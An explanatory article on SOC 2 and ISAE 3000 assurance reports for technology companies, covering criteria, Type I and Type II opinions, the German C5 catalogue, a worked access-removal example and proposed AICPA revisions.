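# SOC 2 and ISAE 3000 assurance reports on technology companies' controls

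## What is an assurance report, and how do SOC 2 and ISAE 3000 fit together?

An assurance report is a signed document in which an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, gives a conclusion on information that someone else is responsible for. Its readers need that information but have no good way to check it themselves. The audit opinion on a company's annual accounts is a familiar example. Technology companies obtain similar reports on the measures they take to protect customers' data and keep their services running.

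SOC 2, short for System and Organization Controls 2, is a type of report with its own criteria, under a scheme owned by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a general standard that sets rules for doing assurance work on subjects other than historical financial information. An accountant can follow both in a single engagement.

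### Why companies ask for these reports

A firm that outsources its payroll or keeps customer records with a cloud host still bears the consequences of the provider's mistakes, but it rarely gets to inspect the provider's systems. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) says in its catalogue of cloud security criteria, *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020), that cloud services depend on heavy standardization and customers usually do not know the details, so they have to place an unusual amount of trust in the provider.

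In accountants' terms, the service organization is the company that provides the service, and a user entity is its customer. A control is a policy, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as a rule that a manager reviews all administrator accounts every quarter. The service auditor is the independent accountant who examines the service organization's controls and signs the opinion.

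The SOC 2 report of OneTrust (2025) is a typical example. OneTrust sells privacy and compliance software to more than 14,000 customers and runs it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It promises to keep the service available 99.95% of the time in each calendar month, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and to destroy confidential data promptly when a customer leaves. Customers notice an outage, but they would find it much harder to learn whether OneTrust destroyed their data. The accounting firm Schellman & Company examined OneTrust's controls for the year to September 30, 2025 and signed one report, which OneTrust can give to existing and prospective customers who know enough about the service to understand it.

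### The parties, the subject matter and the evidence

The text of ISAE 3000 sets out the logic that all such reports share. It applies to reports dated on or after December 15, 2015, and a local edition with updates to July 2022, the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), keeps the same definitions. The IAASB describes five roles:

- The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. In a SOC 2 engagement this is the service organization's management.
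- The measurer or evaluator compares that thing with the criteria and produces a result.
- The engaging party hires the practitioner and agrees the terms.
- The practitioner gathers evidence and signs the conclusion.
- The intended users make decisions using the information.

One organization can fill several of these roles, but the practitioner can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party can be one of the intended users, though not the only one. In many engagements the responsible party is also the measurer and the engaging party, so a company describes its own controls and then picks the accountant who will judge the description. This gives the accountant a commercial reason to please the company. To address this, the IAASB makes it a precondition that practitioners follow an ethics code covering matters such as fees, business relationships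 and long association with a client, and that their firm runs a system of quality control. Practitioners from outside the accounting profession may also use ISAE 3000 if they meet requirements at least as demanding.

The practitioner examines both the underlying subject matter and the subject matter information. The underlying subject matter is what is being measured, such as a factory's greenhouse gas emissions. The subject matter information is the reported result of measuring it against criteria, such as the factory's greenhouse gas statement. In SOC 2, the underlying subject matter is the service organization's system and its controls. The subject matter information is management's description of the system and management's assertion, a signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria.

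An assurance report may cover less than its title suggests, so its subject matter is worth checking. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the service auditor covers the description of one software platform and the design of the controls around it as of August 1, 2025. This is relevant to customers who send METR sensitive material, but the auditor gives no opinion on the quality of METR's tests of AI models.

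Evidence is the information the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion. The IAASB calls its quantity "sufficiency" and its quality "appropriateness". A practitioner can question staff, inspect documents, watch a procedure, repeat a calculation, re-perform a control or ask outsiders for confirmation. The practitioner must consider evidence that contradicts the company's account as well as evidence that supports it, and must ask for a written statement that the company has provided all relevant information. The IAASB describes the resulting evidence as normally "persuasive rather than conclusive".

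### Suitable criteria

Criteria are the benchmarks against which somebody measures the subject matter. Without them, "the controls are good" means whatever the reader would like it to mean. The IAASB allows a practitioner to accept an engagement only if the criteria have five characteristics:

- Relevance: the resulting information helps the intended users decide something.
- Completeness: the information leaves out nothing that would plausibly change those decisions.
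- Reliability: different practitioners, working in similar circumstances, get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information comes out free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can follow it.

The IAASB uses customer satisfaction to illustrate what can serve as a criterion. "Customers should feel well looked after" fails because the IAASB excludes vague descriptions of expectations. Two accountants could study the same company, disagree, and have no way to settle the matter. "The number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction" can pass, because anyone with the complaint records can count them.

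Whether a criterion is suitable depends on the circumstances of the engagement, and more than one can be suitable for the same subject. The IAASB offers both a complaint count and the number of repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase as criteria for customer satisfaction, and the two could rank the same companies differently. A complaint count might also be a poor guide in a business where unhappy customers leave without complaining, so the practitioner would have to ask whether it is complete enough for the report's intended users.

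OneTrust's promises to its customers show the same contrast. Two people with the uptime logs will agree on whether OneTrust kept its promise of 99.95% availability. OneTrust also promises security measures "appropriate to the level of risk", which nobody can test until somebody specifies what counts as appropriate. In SOC 2, the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria partly specify this.

Criteria can come from almost any source, including a statute, an industry group or the company under examination. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to what users need to know and come from law or from a recognized expert body that follows a transparent process. It does not presume this of criteria written for one engagement, and considers it desirable for the intended users or the engaging party to acknowledge that those criteria are suitable. Users must also have access to the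 criteria so that they can understand the conclusion.

Criteria that are unsuitable for a high level of assurance are also unsuitable for a low level, so a practitioner cannot make up for weak criteria by offering less assurance. If suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the practitioner may report on that part alone, but the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The IAASB recognizes that a company could exploit this in sustainability reporting, for example, by submitting its successful programs for assurance and leaving more significant ones with worse results unreported.

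### Reasonable or limited, attestation or direct

The IAASB classifies every assurance engagement in two ways: by how much assurance the practitioner obtains, and by who does the measuring.

The level of assurance depends on engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and states a positive opinion. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts more risk, does less work, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

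Reasonable and limited assurance engagements differ in the kind of work as well as the amount. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner has to understand the controls over how the company prepares its information, and has to do more than ask staff whether those controls exist. For limited assurance, the practitioner may rely more on interviews and broad comparisons of figures, select fewer items and test few controls or none. The practitioner must then state in the report that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The IAASB lets limited assurance range from slightly better than inconsequential to slightly short of reasonable, and it attaches no percentages to either level, so readers need the summary of the practitioner's work to judge how much assurance they are getting. A shortage of evidence is not a valid reason to convert a reasonable assurance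 engagement to a limited one.

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner measures the subject matter against the criteria, and the practitioner concludes whether the result contains a material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner also does the measuring and presents the findings. A company cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by later adding a statement that it accepts responsibility for the measurement. In an attestation engagement, the company must have its own reasonable basis for its claims and cannot rely on the accountant's forthcoming report to provide one.

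SOC 2 is a reasonable assurance attestation engagement. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), its guide for service auditors, uses the American term "assertion-based examination". The AICPA calls reasonable assurance work an "examination" and limited assurance work a "review".

### Misstatements and the forms of conclusion

A misstatement is a difference between the reported information and what a proper measurement would have shown. It can be deliberate or accidental, and omissions count. For cloud providers, the BSI gives examples of material misstatements: wording that hides inadequate, missing or ineffective controls; false or missing details that could matter to customers; and sweeping or one-sided descriptions that could mislead them.

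Suppose a company states that it removed system access for every employee who left last year. The IAASB breaks engagement risk into three components, and all of them apply here:

- Inherent risk is how easily such a statement goes wrong before anyone checks it. With hundreds of leavers and dozens of systems, very easily.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own checks fail to catch the error.
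- Detection risk is the risk that the accountant's tests miss it as well, perhaps because the forgotten account belonged to someone outside the sample.

The accountant directly influences only detection risk, mostly by testing more or testing better. The IAASB treats weighing these risks as a matter of judgment rather than precise calculation. It also accepts that practitioners can rarely reduce engagement risk to zero, because they test selectively, internal control has inherent limits, and people make judgments at every stage. Reasonable assurance is therefore high but not absolute.

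The practitioner ends by giving one of the conclusions below. The sample wording is the IAASB's, and "XYZ law" stands for whatever criteria apply.

| Conclusion | When the practitioner gives it | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, reasonable assurance | The information is right in all material respects | "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" |
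| Unmodified, limited assurance | The work turned up no sign of a material misstatement | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity failed to comply |
| Qualified | A misstatement or a gap in the evidence is material but not pervasive | "except for the effect of the matter described", followed by the usual conclusion |
| Adverse | A misstatement is both material and pervasive | The company's statement "does not present fairly the entity's compliance with XYZ law" |
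| Disclaimer | A gap in the evidence could have material and pervasive effects | "we do not express a conclusion on that statement" |

A clean opinion is an unmodified one. A problem is pervasive if it reaches beyond specific parts of the information, affects a substantial share of it, or concerns a disclosure readers need to understand the rest. Whether a problem is pervasive, and so whether the opinion should be qualified or adverse, is a matter of professional judgment on which two honest accountants could disagree.

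For a user entity, an adverse conclusion means the accountant found that the company's account is wrong, while a disclaimer means the accountant could not determine whether it is. A company might prefer a disclaimer and try to get one by withholding access, so the IAASB tells practitioners to refuse an engagement if they believe that limits on their work in the proposed terms would lead to a disclaimer, unless the law requires them to accept.

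In an attestation engagement, the practitioner checks the company's statement about its controls, and that statement can be accurate even when it admits a serious control failure. The IAASB says that the practitioner should normally respond to such an admission with a qualified or adverse conclusion on the controls themselves. If the terms of the engagement specifically require a conclusion on the statement, however, the practitioner gives an unqualified conclusion and adds a paragraph that draws attention to the failure. A reader who stops at the conclusion will miss that paragraph.

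### How the standards and report types relate

ISAE 3000 contains no security criteria. Practitioners use it for sustainability reports, statements of legal compliance and judgments on value for money. If a vendor offers "an ISAE 3000 report", a buyer learns something about how the practitioner worked, but has to look up which criteria the practitioner applied to find out what the vendor had to achieve. The IAASB also warns that a phrase like "by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers about whether the practitioner followed the standard.

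AICPA staff describe the layers of the American rules in the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). Section AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. Sections in the 200 series set the level of service, with AT-C 205 for assertion-based examinations and AT-C 210 for reviews. Sections in the 300 series add requirements for particular subjects. SOC 2 has no section of its own in that series, so the service auditor works under the general sections and takes the criteria from separate AICPA documents. Companies outside the United States also use SOC 2. For example, the cover of the British company ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) lists AT-C 105 and AT-C 205 as the examination standards.

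SOC 1 does have its own section, AT-C 320, because its subject is narrower. It covers the controls at a service provider that matter to audits of its customers' accounts. If a payroll processor miscalculates wages, for example, the error ends up in its customers' accounts, so the auditors of those accounts need to know how far to rely on the processor. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* shows how the two report types differ. In SOC 1 the service auditor tests controls against objectives that management sets out in its own description, while in SOC 2 the auditor tests them against the Trust Services Criteria. The main readers of a SOC 1 report, besides management, are user entities and their financial auditors. Readers of a SOC 2 report include business partners, prospective customers and regulators who know the system well enough.

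SOC 2 came about because customers wanted more than SOC 1 covers. The Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011) attributes the demand to several prominent breakdowns in internal control and to closer attention from regulators and boards. The AICPA publishes that journal and its members sell these engagements, so it had good reason to see an opportunity, as the article's subtitle acknowledges.

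The international counterpart of SOC 1 is ISAE 3402, "Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization". Like any IAASB assurance standard for a specific subject, it adds to ISAE 3000 rather than replacing it. SOC 1 and ISAE 3402 are close enough that the AICPA's SOC 1 guide has an appendix for accountants who follow both, *Illustrative Service Auditor's Report When Reporting Under Both AT-C Section 320* and ISAE 3402.

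| Subject of the report | American route | International route |
|---|---|---|
| Controls relevant to customers' financial reporting | SOC 1, under AT-C 105, 205 and 320 | ISAE 3000 together with ISAE 3402 |
| Controls over security, availability and similar matters | SOC 2, under AT-C 105 and 205, with the Trust Services Criteria | ISAE 3000, with criteria from another source |

For controls over security, the other source can be the AICPA. In the OneTrust report, Schellman states that it conducted the examination under both the AICPA's attestation standards and ISAE 3000 (Revised), using the AICPA's criteria for the description and its Trust Services Criteria for the controls. The same work and opinion serve both standards. Schellman declares independence under both the American and the international ethics codes. For quality control it cites only the AICPA's standards, which ISAE 3000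 permits if they are at least as demanding as the international ones. A European buyer who sees both standards on such a report is getting the same security criteria as an American buyer.

### C5, the German cloud catalogue

C5 is a clear example of auditors applying the general standard, ISAE 3000, to criteria that a government agency issues. The BSI first published the catalogue in 2016, and the English text of that version, *Cloud Computing Compliance Controls Catalogue (C5)*, already names ISAE 3000 (Revised) as the auditing standard. The agency writes the criteria and leaves the audits to accountants. In his foreword to the 2020 edition, the BSI's president explains that providers sell cloud services worldwide and a national authority would struggle to carry out all the audits alone.

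For the 2020 edition of C5, the BSI changed the German title from a catalogue of requirements to a catalogue of criteria. Cloud providers had rarely copied the requirements into their own procedures. Instead, accountants checked whether each provider's own controls reached the level that C5 demanded. SOC 2 uses criteria in the same way, with management choosing the controls and the auditor judging whether they are enough. The 2020 edition also added direct engagements as an alternative to attestation. In a direct engagement, an accountant examines the cloud provider's service against the criteria and presents the findings, without the provider first issuing a statement for the accountant to check.

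Much of the preparation for C5 and SOC 2 is the same. IBM, which sells cloud services and publicizes its C5 compliance, says C5 reports share criteria and controls with SOC 2 and add some that are unique to C5. The audit firm Rödl (2025) describes an attestation under ISAE 3000 as the way to demonstrate C5 compliance. Both companies have a commercial interest, but their descriptions agree with the BSI's text.

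The BSI published a new edition of C5 on April 7, 2026, with 168 criteria in 17 domains. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), it applies to audit engagements that start on or after June 1, 2027. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* applies that date to the period under assessment instead, which could matter for a provider whose audit begins after the period it covers. KPMG, which also sells the audits, recommends switching early.

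### An opinion is not a certificate

heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* (2026) reports that Germany's digital health system requires a C5 "Type 2 certification". Vendors use the same word when they call themselves "SOC 2 certified". In both cases what the company holds is an accountant's opinion.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security. A certification body audits the organization's management system and issues a certificate if the system conforms. Certification bodies must themselves follow standards, including ISO/IEC 17021-1 for impartiality and competence and ISO/IEC 27006-1 for the accreditation of bodies that certify information security management. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, lists both in its comments on draft requirements for proving compliance with Germany's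 IT security law. It separately lists ISAE 3000 and its German equivalent, IDW PS 860, as the basis for a C5 attestation. Bitkom represents companies that would have to undergo such audits, and it was arguing for procedures they already know, but the distinction it draws between certification and attestation is the usual one.

An assurance report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cover nearly identical security content. The BSI, for example, modelled the 17 areas of C5:2020 on an annex to ISO/IEC 27001. An organization that fails ISO 27001 certification gets no certificate, but an accountant issues a report even when the opinion is qualified or adverse, so having a SOC 2 report does not mean the result was good. The report also contains a description of the system and, if it is Type II, the auditor's tests and their results, so a reader can disagree with the accountant about what the findings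 mean.

A badge on a website lacks that advantage. The IAASB expects practitioners not to report with a symbol unless the written report is readily available alongside it, for example through a link. The full SOC 2 report goes only to specified parties, so a casual visitor to a vendor's website usually sees just the badge.

### The AICPA's 2026 proposals

The AICPA is revising the American attestation standards. On February 26, 2026, its Auditing Standards Board proposed new versions of AT-C 105, 205 and 210, and two new sections on sustainability information. On March 25, it proposed matching amendments to six other sections, including AT-C 320, which governs SOC 1, and AT-C 206, which covers direct examinations. Comments closed on June 30.

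Sustainability reporting is the main motive for the drafts. The accounting firm RSM, in *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* (2026), says they generally align the American rules with ISSA 5000, the international sustainability assurance standard of November 2024. In the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA staff add a second reason, which is that practitioners fill gaps in the attestation standards by borrowing from the standards for financial audits, and this may lead to inconsistent practice. The second reason is the one relevant to SOC 2. Service auditors work under AT-C 105 and 205, so changes to those sections affect every SOC 2 examination, even though SOC 2 did not prompt them.

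The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the auditing standards for government entities, broadly supported the approach. GAO (2026) agreed that the revised AT-C 205 would properly align reasonable assurance in an examination with that in a financial audit. It objected to some of the wording, particularly a change that would allow practitioners to withdraw from an engagement "when practicable" rather than "when possible under applicable law or regulation". It also thought that the proposed review standard for sustainability required so much work that readers might think those reviews provide more assurance than other reviews.

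If the Board adopts the proposals, they will apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. The Board tied that date to a final standard by June 30, 2027 in its questions to commenters. GAO saw no significant problem with the timetable. Firms may adopt the new AT-C 205 earlier, but only together with the new AT-C 105.

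## What does a SOC 2 report contain, and how do Type I and Type II differ?

A SOC 2 Type II report has four main parts, some provided by the company and some by the service auditor. Accounting firms style the report differently but use the same structure, according to Anderson (2024) in *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports*, a guide from the accounting firm Linford & Company.

| Part | Who writes it | What a reader finds there |
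|---|---|---|
| Service auditor's report | The auditor | The opinion and what it covers |
| Management's assertion | The company | A signed statement that the description is accurate and the controls meet the criteria |
| System description | The company, often with the auditor's help | The service, the people and technology behind it, the company's promises to customers, and its controls |
| Controls, tests and results | The company words the controls, and the auditor adds the tests and results | How the auditor checked each control, and what the auditor found |

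A Type I report has only the first three. Some reports also have a closing section where the company responds to problems the auditor found, or maps its controls to other security frameworks.

Management's assertion covers the same points as the auditor's opinion. Management makes it to the best of its knowledge and belief, according to the Journal of Accountancy article of 2011 that introduced SOC 2. (Its author chaired the AICPA task force responsible for the criteria and worked at Ernst & Young, which sells these reports.)

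The system description tells a customer more than any other part of the report about how the service works. The "system" includes buildings, staff, procedures and data as well as computers and software. Before SOC 2, a customer who asked about security might get a list of frequently asked questions, and nobody had defined what an adequate answer looked like. The AICPA now has nine criteria for the description. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were new for periods ending after December 15, 2018. They require the company to disclose its principal commitments to customers and its system incidents. These disclosures help readers judge the company for themselves, because they show what it was trying to achieve and where something went wrong.

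In practice, the division of labor is less clear than the table suggests. Anderson says the auditor will help the company draft both the assertion and the description. Anderson's firm, Linford & Co, says elsewhere that the auditor often drafts the description, the company reviews it, and the auditor then decides whether it meets the description criteria. This is convenient for a small company that has never written such a document, and the company remains responsible for the text, but the auditor may be giving an opinion on a description that the auditor wrote.

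### The Trust Services Criteria

The description criteria are for judging the company's account of its system. For judging the controls themselves, auditors use a second set, which the AICPA sets out in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). There are five categories:

| Category | What the controls are for | Criteria |
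|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage | Common criteria |
| Availability | Keeping systems and information accessible | Common criteria and the A series |
| Processing integrity | Making sure processing is complete, accurate, timely and authorized | Common criteria and the PI series |
| Confidentiality | Protecting information that the company must restrict, such as a customer's trade secrets | Common criteria and the C series |
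| Privacy | Handling personal information properly, from collection to disposal | Common criteria and the P series |

The common criteria draw on 17 principles from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. This is why a report on data security also covers corporate governance. Under criterion CC1.2, for example, the auditor considers whether the board is independent of management and oversees internal control. Most of what an engineer would recognize as security is in the criteria the AICPA added, which cover access, system operations, changes to software and infrastructure, and the risks from vendors and business disruption.

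Security is usually the core of a SOC 2 report, and Anderson says that every Type II report includes it. Under the AICPA's text, an auditor can report on any category alone, but the difference is small because the common criteria apply whichever category the company picks. An auditor reporting only on availability would still apply all of them to availability, then add the A series criteria.

Management chooses the other categories and the services to be covered. The Journal of Accountancy says management should consider what its users need, including their regulatory obligations. Anderson's example is a company with healthcare data, which might add confidentiality and privacy. The auditor usually has to address all the criteria in each chosen category, but the AICPA allows exceptions where a criterion does not fit the service. For instance, a company that never collects personal information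 directly from individuals can leave out the criterion on collecting it.

So a company can leave out a category it finds awkward, but generally not a single criterion within a category it includes. A buyer whose main worry is personal data should check that privacy is in scope, because the opinion in a security-only report does not cover the privacy criteria (the P series). Even when privacy is in scope, the auditor does not give an opinion on compliance with privacy law. The AICPA notes that practitioners generally do not use the Trust Services Criteria for reports on legal compliance, which fall under a separate section of the attestation standards.

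Practitioners also cannot offer a cheaper version of SOC 2 with only limited assurance, because the AICPA's standards prohibit reviews of internal control.

### Points of focus

Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", which describe characteristics that a company and its auditor may want to consider. Criterion CC6.3 is a good example, and the worked example below uses it. It concerns how a company grants, changes and removes access to data and software in line with people's roles. It has four points of focus:

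- The company has a process for creating or changing access with the asset owner's authorization.
- It has a process for removing access when someone no longer needs it.
- It assigns access by role, to keep incompatible functions apart.
- It periodically reviews who has access and under what rules.

None of these is a requirement. The AICPA says that some may not suit a particular company, that management may adapt them or substitute others, and that nobody has to assess whether the company has addressed each one. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly, the test is whether the company's controls materially meet the criteria.

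Accounting firms do not always describe this consistently. The AICPA revised the points of focus in October 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says the revision introduced "new control requirements". Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, also from Linford, says it left the criteria unchanged. Only Colby's reading fits the AICPA's text. Firms that sell SOC 2 work have some reason to make an update sound demanding, although a company that ignored the new points might well have to explain why to its auditor.

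### The company writes its own controls and promises

The AICPA prescribes the criteria but not the controls. CC6.3, for example, does not specify a deadline or particular software for closing a leaver's account. A company can meet the criterion with an HR system that closes accounts automatically or with a manager who follows a checklist.

The company also has a large say in what the controls need to achieve. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA says that in a SOC 2 engagement, those objectives are the company's service commitments and system requirements. Service commitments are what management has declared to customers in contracts, service level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements are how the system needs to function for the company to keep those commitments and follow relevant laws and industry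 guidelines.

The AICPA states that the availability objective sets no minimum level of performance. OneTrust promises 99.95% availability. A competitor that promised 95% could be down for 36 hours in a 30-day month and still meet its commitment. Both companies could receive clean opinions on availability, with nearly identical wording.

A company's commitments cannot exempt it from the law, because system requirements include legal ones. The main limit on weak commitments is probably commercial, since customers can object to them or go elsewhere, but only if they read the principal commitments in the description.

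### Where the report stops

Most technology companies depend on other companies, and every service depends to some extent on its customers using it sensibly. A SOC 2 report has ways to distinguish the company's own responsibilities from those of the other companies and its customers.

A subservice organization is a vendor whose own controls the company needs in order to keep its commitments. A payroll processor that rents space in a data center, for example, needs the data center's operator to keep strangers away from the servers. The Department of Labor notes that management may choose between two ways of treating such a vendor:

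- Under the carve-out method, the description leaves out the vendor's controls, and the auditor does not test them. The company lists the controls it assumes the vendor has. Accountants call these complementary subservice organization controls.
- Under the inclusive method, the description covers the vendor's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them together with the company's own.

The inclusive method gives the reader more information, but it needs the vendor's cooperation, and a large cloud provider has little reason to let every customer's auditor examine its controls. With a carve-out, a reader who also wants to know about the vendor's controls has to get the vendor's own report, which may have carve-outs too, and check that it covers the controls the company assumed the vendor had.

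Even with a carve-out, CC9.2 requires the company to assess and manage the risks its vendors pose, and the points of focus mention checking their performance periodically. So the auditor can examine how the payroll processor monitors its data center without examining the data center.

Another type of AICPA report, SOC for Cybersecurity, does not offer this choice. The Department of Labor explains that, for these reports, management is responsible for all the controls in its security program, including those a third party performs, and the description has to cover them. The AICPA could therefore have set a different rule for SOC 2, though a cybersecurity report covers a company's whole program and contains no list of tests for customers to review.

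Complementary user entity controls are the controls that the service organization expects its customers to operate. Anderson gives the example of software that lets each customer add and remove its own users. If a customer's employee resigns, only the customer knows, and only the customer can close the account promptly. The former employee might continue to log in even if the service organization has excellent controls over its own staff's access, and the clean opinion would still be right. These expectations appear in the system description, and the customer has to find them there and assign somebody to meet them.

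### Who may read it, and the SOC 3 alternative

The auditor restricts a SOC 2 report to readers who know enough about the system. The Department of Labor lists what they should understand, including how the system interacts with customers and vendors and which risks threaten the company's commitments. The stated reason is that other readers might misunderstand the report. Someone who does not know what a carve-out is could easily think the opinion covers the whole service. The Journal of Accountancy tells the auditor to agree with management on the restriction and the intended readers. Anderson says a company should not make the report public.

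A SOC 3 report is meant for the public, and a company can post it on its website. The auditor uses the same Trust Services Criteria as in a SOC 2 report and gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, but the report has only a short description of the system and no detailed list of tests and results. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a company may choose SOC 3 to avoid disclosing details of its controls, but many users will find that the report lacks the detail they need.

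Because of this restriction, journalists, researchers and consumers can usually see the auditor's opinion in a SOC 3 report but not the exceptions behind it. A clean SOC 3 opinion looks the same whether the auditor found several late account removals or none.

### What the two opinions say

Type I and Type II reports differ in the time they cover and in whether the auditor gives an opinion on how well the controls worked.

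| The auditor's opinion on | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| The description | It presents the system that the company had designed and put in place on a stated date, in line with the description criteria | The same, throughout a stated period |
| The design of the controls | If the controls worked, they would give reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments and system requirements, based on the chosen Trust Services Criteria | The same, throughout the period |
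| The operation of the controls | No opinion | The controls did work throughout the period, and gave that reasonable assurance |

For a Type I report, the auditor has to determine whether the company's description of its controls matches what exists, not just review written policies. If the company describes a quarterly review of access but has never set one up, the description is wrong. But a company can have a control in place on the chosen date and stop using it the following week.

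"Reasonable assurance" has two meanings here. The auditor has reasonable assurance that the opinion is right, which is the sense used in the IAASB's standard for this level of engagement. The opinion is that the company's controls gave it reasonable assurance of meeting its commitments. Neither means that the company met every commitment.

Management decides which type to buy and, for Type II, how long the period is. In 2011 the Journal of Accountancy said there was no generally accepted minimum, but that the period should be long enough for the auditor to form an opinion and for readers to find the report useful. Anderson gives 6, 9 or 12 months as the usual lengths, with 12 the most common. The audit work typically takes a few weeks and costs between $20,000 and $100,000, and the company normally has the report within a month or two after the period ends. Customers then expect a new report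 each year, with no gap between the periods.

### A worked example: the leavers

In this invented example, a payroll processor has promised customers that only authorized staff can see their employees' salaries. To help meet CC6.3, a real criterion, it has written a control requiring that leavers lose access within one working day. A second control is a quarterly review in which managers check who has access to what.

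Suppose the auditor first issues a Type I report as of September 30, 2025. The auditor reads the policy, talks to the HR and IT staff who carry it out, and perhaps follows one recent departure from the HR notice to the closed account. The auditor must also consider whether the design meets the company's commitments. A deadline of one working day is probably acceptable for most staff. But if the company had promised customers that it cuts off access at the moment of departure, the design would be unsuitable even if IT always met the deadline.

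If the auditor finds no problems, they can say that the description was accurate on September 30 and that the controls, if they worked as designed, would give reasonable assurance that the company meets its commitments. The auditor gives no opinion on whether IT closed accounts on time.

The **Type II report** covers the next year, to September 30, 2026, during which 80 people leave. The auditor gets a list of them, checks that the list is complete, and selects 25 from across the year. For each one, the auditor compares the last working day in the HR records with the time at which IT closed the account. IT met the deadline for 24 of them. The other employee left on Friday, March 6, so IT should have closed the account by Monday, March 9, but closed it on March 16, five working days late.

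The part of the report on tests and results might then include these rows:

| Criterion | The company's control | The auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.3 | Leavers lose access within one working day | For 25 of 80 leavers, compared the last working day with the time of account closure | Exception: for 1 of 25 leavers, IT closed the account five working days late |
| CC6.3 | Managers review all access every quarter | Inspected two of the four quarterly reviews | No exceptions |

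One in 25 is 4%. At that rate, there would be about three late closures among all 80 leavers, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

**From the exception to the opinion.** An exception concerns a single instance, while the opinion concerns whether the controls as a whole gave reasonable assurance of meeting the commitments. To get from one to the other, the auditor would work through questions such as these:

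1. Is it a real exception? HR may have recorded the wrong leaving date, or the employee may have stayed on for a week as a contractor.
2. Why did it happen? One forgotten email is different from a fault that affects everybody who leaves from a particular office. If the cause looks systematic, the auditor needs to test more leavers.
3. What could the person do with the account, and did they do anything? Five extra days in the meeting-room calendar matter less than five days in the salary database.
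4. Did another control deal with the risk? The quarterly review would eventually catch a forgotten account, but it is not much help with a delay of five days. If the employee handed in the only laptop that could connect to the system, the risk was much smaller.
5. Given all this, did the controls together still materially meet CC6.3?

No fixed number of exceptions settles the last question, and the AICPA says that applying the criteria requires judgment. If the employee had an ordinary account and never used it after leaving, and the delay was a one-off slip, the auditor would most likely record the exception in the table and give a clean opinion. The company could use the closing section to explain that IT has since automated the step, but the auditor's opinion would not normally cover that explanation.

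In a more serious version of this case, the employee was a database administrator who logged in twice after March 6 and copied salary records. The account was still active because HR's notices never reached the team that manages database accounts. The count is still one in 25, but the fault would affect every database administrator who left, it involved a central promise to customers, and no other control stopped it. The auditor would probably issue a qualified opinion, describing the failure and stating that the controls operated effectively except for those over removing access. An adverse opinion would be possible if many of the company's controls had similar faults.

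The result also depends on how the company worded its control. If the payroll processor had written "within ten working days", the ordinary employee's account would have closed on time and the table would show no exceptions. The auditor could object that ten days is too slow for the promise to customers, but that would be an argument about the control's design, and CC6.3 gives no figure to settle it. Wolf & Company mentions immediate restriction of access for dismissed remote employees among the topics of the 2022 points of focus, which would strengthen the auditor's argument but not settle it. A company with strict controls can therefore have more exceptions in its report than a company with lax ones, and a reader who only counts exceptions will wrongly rank the lax company higher.

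### The 2026 drafts

The AICPA is proposing to replace the Trust Services Criteria. It announced the draft on October 28, 2026, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried, and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If the AICPA approves them, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, and companies may adopt them earlier.

Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would reorganize the criteria, merge overlapping ones, delete some that are no longer needed, add others where the AICPA thinks more attention is due, and make the wording consistent. The stated aim is to make SOC 2 reports clearer and easier to use.

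Some of the present awkwardness arises because one set of criteria serves several kinds of report, including reports on a company's entire cybersecurity program and on manufacturers' supply chains. That is why the AICPA writes "the entity's objectives" and leaves the reader to work out what they are in each case. According to KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and accountants preparing for the change, the AICPA is expected to move to criteria specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. That would allow plainer wording, but would not by itself change who writes the commitments.

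The draft also deals with AI. Umesh lists new points of focus on these subjects:

- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- manipulation of a model through its prompts
- data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the data a model learns from
- management of training data
- disclosure that a model generated an output
- risks from automated decisions

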